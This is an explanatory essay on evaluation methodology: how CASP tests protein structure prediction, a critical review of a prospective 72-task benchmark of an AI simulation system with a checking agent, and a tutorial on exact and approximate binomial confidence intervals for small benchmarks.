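CASP's most famous result came in its fourteenth round, in 2020, when DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 as group 427. Its models had a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Even on the hardest targets they usually scored above 80, while the best models from other groups scored below 60. *Protein Structure Prediction* also reports results on the TM-score, another measure of similarity with a maximum of 1. AlphaFold 2 averaged 0.91 over 87 targets, against 0.74 for the best of the other methods the paper compares. The first AlphaFold had won in 2018, but it produced the best model for only about a third of the targets.

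The assessors were suspicious at first. At a meeting in August 2020 one of them, Nick Grishin, said that the group was either close to solving the folding problem "or they cheated somehow". Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, could check using a protein from a microbe. They had held X-ray data on it for almost a decade without working out its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer.

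They entered the protein as a target and used the submitted models as starting guesses for interpreting the X-ray data. They solved the structure easily with AlphaFold 2's models. Other teams' models had the right overall shape but too many local errors to work. This was only one protein, but the check did not depend on anyone's honesty or on the choice of score.

The rest of the design had already ruled out most other explanations. The organisers chose the targets, whose structures had not been released, so DeepMind could not have trained on them. The assessors did not know whose models they were judging. DeepMind's lead was too large for any plausible change in the scoring to reverse. Moult concluded at the closing conference that researchers had solved structure prediction for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agree for most proteins, provided that the protein has a stable fold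 and the program can consult databases of known sequences and structures.

### CASP16 and the plateau

Four years later the field had moved on to harder problems, with mixed success. The table's figure for how many complexes the leading groups got right comes from *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, and the other figures come from Kryshtafovych and colleagues.

| CASP16 category | Test set | Result |
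|---|---|---|
| Single proteins | 42 targets | The best models had the right fold for every target, with little improvement since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | 40 targets | Leading groups predicted slightly more than half to high accuracy |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | 8 targets | The most successful group still did poorly on 3 |
| RNA | 42 targets | Almost all models were poor when no related structure was public |
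| Proteins with small drug-like molecules | 228 complexes | AlphaFold 3, which was not competing, beat every team, with a median error just over 1 ångström |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | 10 targets | 5 partial successes, of which 1 was highly accurate for a previously unknown shape |

The plateau for single proteins probably reflects experimental error. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions now agree with experiments about as closely as that error allows. This does not explain the results for RNA, where deep learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute those results to a shortage of known RNA structures to train on.

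The 228 drug-like complexes involve only four proteins, and 189 of them involve the same one. The organisers ran a traditional program for comparison, and it did badly mainly because of its results on one of the four proteins. A result on such a test may depend heavily on which proteins the drug companies happened to supply.

In another CASP16 experiment, the organisers gave teams about 8,000 ready-made models for most targets to see how well they could select among them. Over 60% of the leading groups improved. But the experiment also gave teams more time to use AlphaFold 3, which was then available only through a website that allowed 20 jobs a day per account, so Yuan and colleagues could not separate the benefit of the supplied models from that of the extra time.

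### When the targets change

The targets are different in every round, so a rise in scores may only mean that the targets were easier. Between 2022 and 2024, the highest average GDT_HA of any team rose from 71.6 to 77.4. Yuan and colleagues compared this with ColabFold, a public server based on AlphaFold 2 that had changed little between the rounds. ColabFold's average rose more, from 64.7 to 72.2, which suggests that the 2024 targets were easier.

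They then paired targets from the two rounds on which ColabFold had done about equally well. The average of the best scores on each target was 80.80 for 2022 and 81.01 for 2024, a difference easily explained by chance (p = 0.92). ColabFold is a good but imperfect yardstick, because its operators had updated its databases and some of its model weights. If those updates made it more accurate, the 2024 targets were harder than the 2022 targets they were paired with, and the comparison understates the field's progress.

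Another weakness is that related structures may already be public. The assessors found that the archive held a structure with the same sequence as one CASP16 protein, solved before the round began, so they judged that protein unsuitable for testing how its two parts fit together. For single proteins in general, they found no significant link between having a related structure available and model quality. For RNA, success depended mostly on whether such a structure was available. For molecules with several shapes, the assessors often could not tell whether a good model was a prediction or an adaptation of a known structure.

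The organisers have tried to limit this for years. In 2018 they asked that targets with known relatives ideally share no more than half their sequence with those relatives. For 2026 they asked specifically for RNA, DNA and immune complexes without known relatives. They also planned a shorter prediction window for RNA and DNA, because laboratories can now solve some of those structures quickly.

CASP's targets are also whatever structures laboratories happen to be solving, and the organisers prefer difficult ones, so they are not a random sample of proteins. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, a newly solved structure picked at random would on average be easier to predict than most CASP targets. AlphaFold 2's median of 92.4 therefore probably understates its accuracy on typical new structures. The median provides little evidence of its accuracy on proteins whose structures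 nobody can measure, since those never become targets.

Some kinds of protein remain scarce in CASP. The three rounds from 2020 to 2024 included only 15 scored units from proteins that span cell membranes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that predictions for these units were as accurate as those for other proteins, but warned that the sample was small. The organisers still listed membrane proteins among the areas of weakness for 2026 and asked laboratories for more of them.

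### The 2026 round

For CASP17, the organisers concentrated on areas where deep learning still fails, such as immune complexes and RNA. They advised laboratories that a protein is probably not worth submitting if AlphaFold 3 can already model it well. This saves effort on solved problems, but it also selects targets by one system's failures. A method that makes different mistakes from AlphaFold 3 will look better on these targets than on proteins chosen without regard to AlphaFold 3. Average scores will also be hard to compare with those of earlier rounds.

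By early June, CASP had registered 269 groups and released 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and 5 that combined proteins with RNA or DNA. The season ended on September 11, and the conference opened in Rome on November 30. That day, 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had placed first in several categories, including single proteins, protein complexes overall and immune complexes. Their system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects among their models.

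The report relies on information from the winning side and gives rankings without scores. First place in immune complexes could mean a breakthrough or only the best of several poor results in a category where most methods had failed two years earlier.

The 2026 round went ahead after a funding crisis. In July 2025 boboviz (2025), a user of a forum for protein-modelling volunteers, reposted news that CASP's grant from the US National Institutes of Health had run out. The University of California, Davis, was providing emergency support. A centre there handles all of CASP's data, and *Updates to the CASP Infrastructure in 2024* calls it CASP's "operational engine". Later that month boboviz reposted a report by the health news site STAT that Google DeepMind would make a one-time gift, of undisclosed size, to cover about twelve months. CASP's website still names a US government institute as its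 sponsor, but the notice is in a standing footer and does not show who paid for the 2026 round.

The gift of money came from a company whose programs CASP evaluates, and John Jumper, a DeepMind researcher, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. The assessors named for 2026 all work at universities or public research institutes.

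## Seventy-two simulation tasks from twelve outside scientists

CASP's organisers get their secret answers from laboratories already measuring protein structures, but developers in other fields have to find people with suitable problems. Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, reports a prospective benchmark of 72 tasks from 12 outside scientists. The tested system, which Yang's company develops, passed 89%. Yang acknowledges several weaknesses in the design, including the lack of pre-registration.

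### How the system checks a simulation

Scientists use simulations to calculate, for example, how heat spreads through a material or how a drug diffuses through a tumour. A language model can write the simulation code, but the code may run without an error message and still return a wrong answer, which Yang calls a silent failure.

The system has three parts. The Plan Agent uses a language model to turn a request in ordinary language into a structured file. The file specifies the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary and starting conditions, the quantities to calculate and the largest acceptable error. The Execute Agent chooses the numerical settings and runs the calculation. The Judge Agent checks the work of both using fixed mathematical rules rather than a language model.

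Before any code runs, the Judge checks that the units match, that the boundary and starting conditions are compatible, that the problem has a single stable solution, that the numerical method will converge on it, and that the simulation won't require too much computing power. In one test, it rejected a plan to simulate fuel ignition with explicit Euler, a simple method that becomes unstable when some reactions are much faster than others. After the run, the Judge looks for physically impossible results, such as negative concentrations. When a check fails, the system can redesign the simulation up to three times before the Judge rejects the problem.

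A successful run comes with an error bound. If step k has a numerical error of at most ε_k, and later steps can magnify that error by a factor of at most L_k, the total error is at most the sum of the products L_k × ε_k. This is standard mathematics, as Yang acknowledges. The bound covers only numerical error, so a precise solution to the wrong equations would also satisfy it. It also becomes useless near a bifurcation, where L_k grows without limit and a tiny change can switch the outcome, such as which way a loaded column buckles.

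### Organisation and results

The 12 scientists came from 12 institutions in 9 countries and had no earlier involvement with the system or the company. Each submitted six problems from their own research, with their own solutions as baselines. A coordinator from outside the company collected all 72 problems before anyone ran any of them, and sorted them into 18 textbook, 30 standard and 24 frontier tasks. Yang fixed the analysis protocol on December 15, 2025, and shared it with the coordinator before the first run on January 8, 2026. The protocol covered the success criteria, the Judge's checking procedure and the definition of a correct answer.

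| Outcome | Tasks | Share | Average redesigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with an error bound and no quality warning | 58 | 80.6% | 1.4 |
| Correct, with an error bound and a quality warning | 6 | 8.3% | 2.1 |
| Rejected as ill-posed | 3 | 4.2% | not given |
| Rejected because the description was ambiguous | 2 | 2.8% | not given |
| Ran out of memory (64 GB) | 2 | 2.8% | not given |
| Wrong answer | 1 | 1.4% | 3 |

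The denominator includes all 72 tasks, even the two that ran out of memory, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. The wrong answer came from a problem close to the region where the error bounds no longer hold.

Yang describes the three rejections of ill-posed problems as correct because those problems lacked a single stable solution. But the scientists had submitted only problems they had already solved. They may have relied on assumptions they left out of their descriptions, though Yang does not explain the discrepancy. The headline result counts all three as failures, so it would not be inflated even if the rejections were wrong.

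The 58 clean successes were usually a little worse than the experts' own solutions. The median quality was 94% of the expert baseline, half of the results fell between 89% and 98%, and the lowest was 72%.

Yang also reports that the system set up a typical task in 11 minutes, while the scientists had taken three days, which would make it 390 times faster. That ratio counts each day as 24 hours. With eight-hour working days it falls to about 130, and both ratios rely on the scientists' self-reported times. Yang estimates that an analyst could apply the Judge's checks by hand in two to four hours per problem, which would cut the system's advantage to between 10 and 20 times, but nobody tested that comparison.

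### 81%, 89% or 93%

The headline figure of 89% counts 64 of the 72 tasks as passes, 58 of them clean successes and 6 with warnings. Yang gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 95%, which treats the tasks as independent although each scientist wrote six. Counting only the clean successes gives 80.6%. Yang could have reported a higher figure, either 93.1% by also crediting the three rejections of ill-posed problems or 92.8% by dropping those three problems from the test.

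However, the locked protocol may not have determined which figure to headline. Yang does not reproduce the protocol or say whether it named one. In the abstract, "success" covers all 64 tasks, but in the results section only 58 of them are described as "fully successful". A locked definition of a correct answer would not determine whether a correct answer with a warning attached counts as a success.

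The 89% is a reasonable measure of how often the system produced a right answer. But Yang recommends the system for researchers who lack numerical expertise in the field, and they would often be unable to tell a false alarm from a real fault. Five of the six warnings needed consultation to resolve, and the sixth was a false alarm that persisted. 80.6% is therefore the better estimate of how often these researchers would get a usable answer unaided.

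### What removing the Judge shows

Without the Judge, the system passed 38 of the 72 tasks, or 53%. The gap was widest on the hardest tasks.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed with the Judge | Passed without a warning | Passed with no Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 18 | 18 | 14 |
| Standard | 30 | 27 | 25 | 17 |
| Frontier | 24 | 19 | 15 | 7 |
| Total | 72 | 64 | 58 | 38 |

Removing the Judge has a similar effect whichever count is used as the headline figure. On the stricter count, the score falls from 58 of the 72 tasks to 28, a drop of 42 percentage points, compared with 36 on the other count.

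Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so their results can be compared task by task. Yang does not report how many tasks only the version without the Judge passed, but it can be at most eight, because the full system failed only eight. In that worst case, 34 tasks would favour keeping the Judge and 8 would favour removing it. If the tasks are independent and the two versions equally good, the probability of a split at least that uneven is below 1 in 10,000.

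It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from the mathematical checks, because the Judge also decides when the system tries again. Removing it probably removes the extra attempts too. In *Designing Any Imaging System from Natural Language* (2026), a companion paper on a similar system, Yang reports that the version without a Judge made no redesigns. The 72-task benchmark lacked a fairer control that would get the same number of attempts without the checks.

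Some indirect evidence suggests that the checks themselves matter. When Yang removed only the check for a stable solution and a convergent method, the number of passes fell from 64 to 50. Removing only the check on units lowered it to 60. In both cases, the remaining checks could still trigger new attempts.

The standard for passing without the Judge is also unclear. With the Judge, a pass requires an error bound. For the 12 development problems, one of Yang's tables shows no error bounds without the Judge, but another shows them for about 7. If the first table is right, the 38 passes must include answers without bounds. The comparison would then hold the version without the Judge to a more lenient standard and understate the Judge's contribution.

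The paper's other main claim is that the Judge cut silent failures from 42% to 1.5% across 134 cases. Those cases combine the 72 outside tasks with the 12 development problems and 50 inputs designed to break the system, so only a little over half come from the prospective benchmark. The 1.5% is two failures, but Yang's list of the 50 inputs shows three wrong answers that the final audit missed, which would make the rate 2.2%.

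### The missing registration and the missing freeze

Yang states that nobody registered the benchmark before it ran. Yang later submitted a registration to OSF Registries, a public archive for research plans, with timestamps meant to document the December lock. But a late registration proves only that the plan existed when Yang submitted it. For the earlier date, readers have to trust Yang and a coordinator whom the paper does not name. A hash commitment published in December would have proved that the plan existed then.

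The paper also doesn't give the dates when the scientists submitted their tasks or when the company first saw them. If the company saw any before December 15, it could have tailored the protocol to them. The coordinator held the tasks until execution, which makes this less likely.

Yang does not report that the company froze the system for the benchmark, which is a larger gap. If the company ran the tasks one after another, it could have fixed faults exposed by the early tasks before running the later ones, though nothing in the paper indicates that it did.

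The paper is inconsistent even about which language model the system used. In the methods section, Yang names Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic released on February 17, 2026, 40 days after the first run (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.6*; Epoch AI, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*).

In the supplement, Yang names an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model currently in use. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired that version from its own service on October 28, 2025, ten weeks before the first run. The model may still have been available through Amazon. An Amazon notice quoted in Educative's *The final countdown for Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2025) gave December 1, 2025 as the end of "public extended access" and March 1, 2026 as the model's end of life.

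The explanation could be innocent. The runs may have continued past February 17, or Yang may have updated one part of the paper and not the other. But if the company repeated the benchmark with a newer model, the 89% could come from a second attempt, made after the company had seen every task. Yang says the public archive contains complete transcripts of every run, which should show which model the system used.

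### Secret tasks with existing solutions

The tasks were hidden from the company but not necessarily new. The scientists had already solved all 72, and Yang does not say how many of the solutions they had published. The 18 textbook tasks, at least, had known solutions or were established benchmarks.

Willison gives August 2025 as Sonnet 4.6's reliable knowledge cutoff. If the system used that model, the model's training data could have included any paper the scientists published before then. Such a paper would often contain the equations, the parameters and a suitable numerical method, which are much of what the Plan Agent has to work out. CASP avoids most of this problem by using unreleased structures.

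The textbook tasks are the clearest cases of possible exposure. The system passed 46 of the other 54 tasks (85%), including 40 (74%) without a warning. The lower scores do not measure contamination, because these tasks were also harder and some may still draw on published research. Exposure should distort the comparison between the system with and without the Judge less than it distorts the overall 89% pass rate, provided both versions used the same model.

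A simple precaution would have been to ask the scientists which of their solutions were public before the first run and report those tasks separately.

### Who decided what was correct

Yang calls the tasks "blinded" because the coordinator held them until the test. The scientists who wrote the tasks graded the results against their own solutions, and the paper describes no blinding of these graders. They knew the problems well and had no relationship with the company, and numerical baselines leave less room for favouritism than essays or proofs. But Yang does not say whether the graders knew which version of the system had produced an answer, or who took part in the consultations that resolved the five warnings.

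In a smaller test, five other scientists each set one problem without guidance on format. All five answers came with error bounds, and the scientists judged four correct. One of the four, a calculation of gas falling onto a compact object, left out relativistic effects that the request had not mentioned. A stricter grader might have expected the system to include them.

A chemical engineer accepted the fifth answer, a reactor simulation, only in part. Its mass transfer rates matched the expected ones only to within 20%, because the system had used a standard approximation instead of calculating the flow near the surfaces in detail. This answer too had an error bound, but the bound covered the error in solving the chosen equations, and the engineer also cared whether they were the right equations.

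### The company's interest and Yang's safeguards

Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of NextGen PlatformAI C Corp, which develops the system. On its product site, Physics World Model, the company offers the Judge and its protocol for free and describes a hosted platform with extra tools as the paid part of the business. The company therefore stands to gain if scientists trust the Judge's certificates. Yang calls this a significant conflict of interest and lists four safeguards, which Yang says "reduce but do not eliminate" it.

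The coordinator is the most important of them, because someone outside the company who holds all 72 tasks can notice if any are missing from the results. But the coordinator could enforce only what the protocol contained, and readers cannot confirm what happened without the coordinator's name or a statement from that person.

Because outside scientists wrote the tasks, the company could not write easy ones itself. But Yang withholds the scientists' names until they consent to publication, and the supplement lacks the table of scientists that the paper cites. Readers cannot yet check the scientists' independence or ask them how they graded the answers.

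As a third safeguard, three researchers at US universities ran the system on their own computers and obtained results with error bounds for all 12 development problems. Yang had used those problems to design the Judge, and notes that a perfect score on them was expected. The researchers also started from finished specification files, so they did not test how well the Plan Agent translates ordinary language into such files. It had made errors in that translation on 4 of 20 deliberately vague or incomplete requests. Their work shows that the software runs elsewhere and gives similar answers, but it does not replicate any of the 72 blinded tasks.

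The last safeguard is the public archive of code, tasks, expert baselines and transcripts. Critics can use it to recount the results under a different rule or look for changes to the system between runs. Because the tasks are now public, they can no longer be used as a secret test.

As of December 2026, no other group appears to have replicated the 72-task benchmark, and the paper does not seem to have been revised since its first version, dated March 27, 2026. The companion paper on imaging supports the result only weakly. In that study, Yang tested a similar system on 12 kinds of imaging, with five trials of each. The full system kept its errors within the predicted bounds on all 12, while the version without a Judge did so on an average of 6.4. Yang designed, ran and reported both studies.

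## Exact confidence intervals for a few dozen tasks

Yang's system passed 64 of 72 tasks, or 88.9%, but another 72 tasks from similar scientists would probably have given a slightly different score. A confidence interval is a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the observed score. For pass-or-fail tasks, C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson showed in 1934 how to calculate one from the binomial distribution, without the approximations that work only for large samples.

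### Deriving the interval

Suppose a system has the same chance p of passing each of n tasks, and the results are independent. The number of passes, X, then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks out of n. Given x passes, Clopper and Pearson reject a value of p as too low if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of x or more passes, and as too high if it gives less than a 2.5% chance of x or fewer. The remaining values form the 95% interval.

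If a system passes 64 of 72 tasks, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate is 79.3% to 95.1%. The lower limit is the rate at which 64 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 75%, that chance is only 0.3%, so the test rejects 75%. At 80%, it is 3.5%, so the test does not reject 80%. The upper limit is the rate at which 64 or fewer passes would occur 2.5% of the time. At a true rate of 95%, that chance is 2.7%, so 95% is just inside the interval.

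Nobody needs to search for these limits by trial and error. Imagine drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each task, and counting the task as a pass if its number is below p. There are at least x passes exactly when the x-th smallest number is below p. That number follows a beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, so the limits are quantiles of beta distributions. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives them in this form, where α is 0.05 for a 95% interval:

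- lower limit = Beta(α/2; x, n − x + 1)
- upper limit = Beta(1 − α/2; x + 1, n − x)

For Yang's score, the exact 95% confidence limits are the 2.5% quantile of Beta(64, 9) and the 97.5% quantile of Beta(65, 8). In a spreadsheet, `BETA.INV(0.025,64,9)` and `BETA.INV(0.975,65,8)` return them. With 15 passes in 30 tasks, the same formulas give 31% to 69%.

Yang reports the interval as 80% to 95% and labels it Clopper–Pearson, but the exact Clopper–Pearson lower limit rounds to 79%. The difference matters only if someone wants to claim that the true rate is above 80%, which the two-sided interval does not support. A one-sided 95% test would support that claim, because putting the whole 5% error allowance on one side raises the lower limit to 80.8%. The protocol should therefore state beforehand which one the organisers will use.

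The 95% describes the method, not any single interval. If many teams ran such tests, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate of the system tested. An interval misses the true rate only when the number of passes falls in one of two tails, each with a probability of at most 2.5%. Because passes come in whole numbers, each tail's probability is usually below that limit. With 30 tasks, the coverage (the percentage of tests whose interval contains the true rate) is 95.7% for a true rate of 50% and 99.2% for a true rate of 90%.

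### Perfect scores and the rule of three

If a system passes all n tasks, the upper limit is 100% and the lower limit is (α/2)^(1/n). For 30 passes in 30 tasks, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/30), or 88.4%, so a perfect score on 30 tasks is compatible with a system that fails more than one task in ten.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the one-sided version. If a system with failure rate f has a 5% chance of passing n tasks in a row, then (1 − f)^n = 0.05. For small f, this gives f ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. After 30 straight passes, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%). *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* (Agresti and Coull, 1998) gives 3.69/n for the two-sided interval.

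A system must pass 299 times without a failure to support the claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails less than 1% of the time. The same rule limits the success rate when every attempt fails. At 99% confidence, it gives the 4.7% limit that Ning and colleagues reported after 96 failed attempts.

### Why the textbook interval fails

Most introductory courses teach a simpler interval based on the normal distribution. With p̂ as the observed score, it is

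p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

When a system passes 30 of 30 tasks, p̂(1 − p̂) is zero, so the 95% Wald interval runs from 100% to 100%, even though 30 successes can't prove that the system never fails. At 29 of 30, the interval runs from 90% to 103%, and a success rate can't exceed 100%.

The formula also performs badly for mid-range pass rates, and adding tasks does not reliably help. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated its true coverage for a system that passes half of all tasks. Coverage is 95.1% with 17 tasks but 91.9% with 40. It fluctuates because scores are whole numbers, so a small change in the number of tasks or the true pass rate can change which scores produce intervals that contain the true rate.

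Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) made the same case for language-model tests in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated thousands of small evaluations with known success rates. Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the CLT contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. On a real 20-question test of tool use, some of these intervals had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%. They also found that the bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, gave intervals that were too narrow.

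### Three narrower alternatives

Statisticians have proposed many intervals that avoid these failures and are usually narrower than Clopper–Pearson. Three are common.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but calculates the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from the observed score. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z/(n + z²) × √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4)

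This pulls the centre of the interval towards 50%, and its width does not vanish at a perfect score.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It starts from the prior distribution Beta(½, ½) for p and updates it with the results. Its limits are the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of Beta(x + ½, n − x + ½), except that Brown and colleagues set the upper limit to 100% after a perfect score and the lower limit to 0% after no passes.

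The mid-p interval uses the two Clopper–Pearson tests but counts only half the probability of the observed score in each tail. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the mid-p interval's coverage can therefore fall below 95%, so it does not meet the strict definition of a confidence interval.

| Method | 64 of 72 | 15 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
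| Clopper–Pearson | 79.3% to 95.1% | 31.3% to 68.7% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Mid-p | 80.0% to 94.7% | 32.5% to 67.5% | 90.5% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 80.1% to 94.6% | 32.8% to 67.2% | 92.0% to 100% |
| Wilson | 79.6% to 94.3% | 33.2% to 66.8% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Normal | 81.6% to 96.1% | 32.1% to 67.9% | 100% to 100% |

Yang's printed limits match the rounded mid-p and Jeffreys intervals, but the table does not show whether Yang used either method or made a rounding error.

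### Are exact intervals too wide?

Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for 40 tasks or fewer. Agresti and Coull also consider it too wide. They averaged each method's coverage over all true rates from 0% to 100%. With 30 tasks, the average was 97.3% for Clopper–Pearson, 95.8% for mid-p, 95.2% for Wilson and 87.5% for the normal interval. They think most people who use a 95% interval expect it to contain the true rate 95% of the time on average, not at least 95% in the worst case.

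Several statisticians objected in comments published with Brown and colleagues' paper. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%". Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta disagreed that too much coverage is as bad as too little. They also pointed to other exact intervals that are narrower than Clopper–Pearson. Thulin prefers Clopper–Pearson because these narrower intervals have awkward properties. For example, one of them can give a 90% interval that extends outside its 95% interval.

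In their rejoinder, Brown and colleagues argue that most statistical models are only approximately true, so any coverage calculated from them is approximate too. They concede that the binomial model can sometimes be very accurate. It often is for coin tosses, but benchmark tasks are rarely independent, and without independence even the "exact" interval is not guaranteed to achieve its stated coverage.

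Still, there are good reasons to prefer guaranteed coverage for a pre-registered claim. The organisers test one system with one true rate, so good average coverage over all possible rates may not help them. The Wilson interval's coverage is lowest near 0% and 100%, and strong systems often score near 100%. Suppose a system's true rate is just above 98.2% and it attempts ten tasks. If it fails one, the Wilson interval ends at 98.2% and misses the true rate. The system will fail at least one task about 16% of the time, so coverage is only about 84%. Agresti and Coull note that the ranges of true rates with such poor coverage are small. With 20 or more tasks, Wilson's coverage falls below 90% for no more than 1% of possible rates.

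The guarantee also adds fairly little to the interval's width. Thulin shows that the Clopper–Pearson interval is wider than the Wilson or Jeffreys interval by about 1/n, almost regardless of the true rate. The difference is 1.4 percentage points for 72 tasks and about 3 points for 30, but 10 points for 10 tasks. To get an interval 20 points wide, a team would need about ten more tasks with Clopper–Pearson than with Jeffreys.

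*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) recommends Clopper–Pearson when it is essential to be conservative, but not in most practical cases. It is essential for a registered claim that a system exceeds some threshold, while Wilson is usually good enough for an exploratory comparison of many prompts.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, which treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. Their main simulations drew the true rates from that same uniform distribution, which favours the Bayesian interval. When they drew the rates from other distributions, the Bayesian interval still generally did at least as well as the normal interval. These results are a good reason to stop using the normal interval, but a weaker reason to prefer the Bayesian interval to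 Clopper–Pearson in a test where undercoverage would be a serious problem.

The organisers should name their chosen method in the protocol. A team that chose after seeing Yang's result could report the Jeffreys lower limit of 80.1% instead of the Clopper–Pearson limit of 79.3%, and claim to have cleared an 80% threshold.

### Tasks from the same author

All the intervals so far assume that tasks are independent. Tasks can differ in difficulty without breaking this assumption. If the organisers draw every task independently from the same source, the number of passes is still binomial, and p is the average success rate over that source. If they fix the mix of easy and hard tasks beforehand, the score varies somewhat less than the binomial formula implies, so the interval is, if anything, too wide.

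Dependence is more serious. A scientist who studies fluid flow will probably submit several fluid problems, and a system that handles one of them may well handle the rest. Let ρ be the correlation between results on two tasks from the same author, and m the number of tasks per author. The variance of the score is then larger than the binomial formula gives by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

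The effective sample size is the number of tasks divided by this factor. Yang's 12 scientists submitted six tasks each. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.5, and the 72 tasks carry as much information as 48 independent ones. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 2.5, and the 72 tasks are equivalent to about 29. At the same score, the Clopper–Pearson interval widens from 79–95% to roughly 76–96% for 48 tasks or 72–97% for 29. These wider intervals are approximations without guaranteed coverage, and the true correlation is unknown.

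With 12 authors and a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size cannot exceed 12/0.3, or 40, however many tasks each author writes. Having 36 authors write two tasks each would raise it from 29 to 55 with the same total number of tasks.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured such correlations on two real benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic has many versions of each school maths problem, made by filling in a template, and ρ between versions of the same problem was about 0.74. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each came from a different template, but 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, so its coverage was 99% with 100 templates and 51% with ten.

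Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified were much less alike, with a typical ρ of about 0.04. Even so, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two randomly chosen projects gave about as much precision as 26 drawn at random from the whole benchmark. The correlation between tasks from one scientist probably lies between those for projects and templates, but nobody seems to have measured it for a test like Yang's.

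The usual remedy is to estimate the correlation from the test itself, for example by resampling each author's tasks as a group instead of individually. This fails with very few sources. When Qiu drew all 40 SWE-bench tasks from one project, the resampling intervals never contained the true score, because one project isn't enough to estimate how much projects differ. Qiu instead took ρ from earlier results and multiplied the ordinary interval's width by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage to between 93% and 98% for scores based on average success per attempt.

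Organisers of a secret benchmark have no earlier results on their tasks, but they can estimate ρ from a pilot with other authors. Qiu warns that a pilot can leak information if versions of the same original question appear in both the pilot and the main test.

Bowyer and colleagues also tried a Bayesian model that allows success rates to differ between groups of questions. In their simulations with grouped questions, it was the only method with accurate coverage at every sample size. Here too, they generated the data from the same kind of model that they used to analyse it.

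### Repeated runs and hand-picked tasks

Running a system five times on each of 72 tasks gives 360 results, but repeated runs on the same task are correlated, so the design effect applies here as well. With a correlation of 0.8 between runs, the 360 results carry about as much information as 86 independent tasks, and no number of further runs could raise that above 90. If the system passed 320 of the 360, treating the results as independent would give an interval of 85% to 92%, which is too narrow.

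Repeated runs help measure how often the system succeeds on these particular 72 tasks, but they provide no information about how it would do on a 73rd. They remove some of the chance variation between attempts and show whether a pass was a fluke.

The interval around 64 of 72 is meant to apply to such new tasks, but Yang's scientists chose their tasks themselves instead of drawing them at random. At best, the interval describes the success rate on further tasks that similar scientists, recruited in the same way, would choose under the same instructions. That population is partly imaginary, and readers have to judge whether it resembles the work they care about.

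A wider confidence interval does not correct for biased task selection. If scientists tend to submit tidy problems, the score will overstate performance on messy ones, and testing 1,000 tidy problems would only estimate the wrong rate more precisely.

### Comparing two systems on the same tasks

Readers often compare two systems by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap. This is a poor test, even when the systems attempt different tasks, because it misses many real differences. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, a difference is significant at the 5% level once it exceeds about 2.8 standard errors, but the 95% intervals overlap until it reaches about 3.9.

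When both systems attempt the same tasks, separate intervals also do not account for which tasks each system passed. The exact McNemar test, which is a sign test, uses that information. It excludes the tasks that both systems passed or both failed, which favour neither. Let b be the number of tasks that only system A passed and c the number that only system B passed. If the systems are equally good, each of these b + c tasks is equally likely to favour A or B. The p-value is the probability, if so, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

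Suppose A passes 24 of 30 tasks and B passes 17. Their intervals are 61–92% and 37–75%, which overlap. The same two scores can arise in different ways:

| | Only A passed | Only B passed | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| B passed nothing that A failed | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| Each passed some that the other failed | 10 | 3 | 0.092 |

At the usual 5% significance level, A is better in one case but not the other, although the scores and intervals are identical. Organisers should therefore publish the result for every task. The earlier comparison of Yang's system with and without the Judge used a worst case because Yang reports only totals.

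The test also cannot reach the 5% level unless the two systems differ on at least six tasks, and with exactly six, all must favour the same system. With five, even a 5–0 split gives a p-value of 0.0625.

Dependence between tasks affects this test too. A simple fix is to count the authors whose tasks favoured each system. With 12 authors and no ties, a 10–2 split gives a p-value of 0.039. This discards some information, but it assumes independence only between authors.

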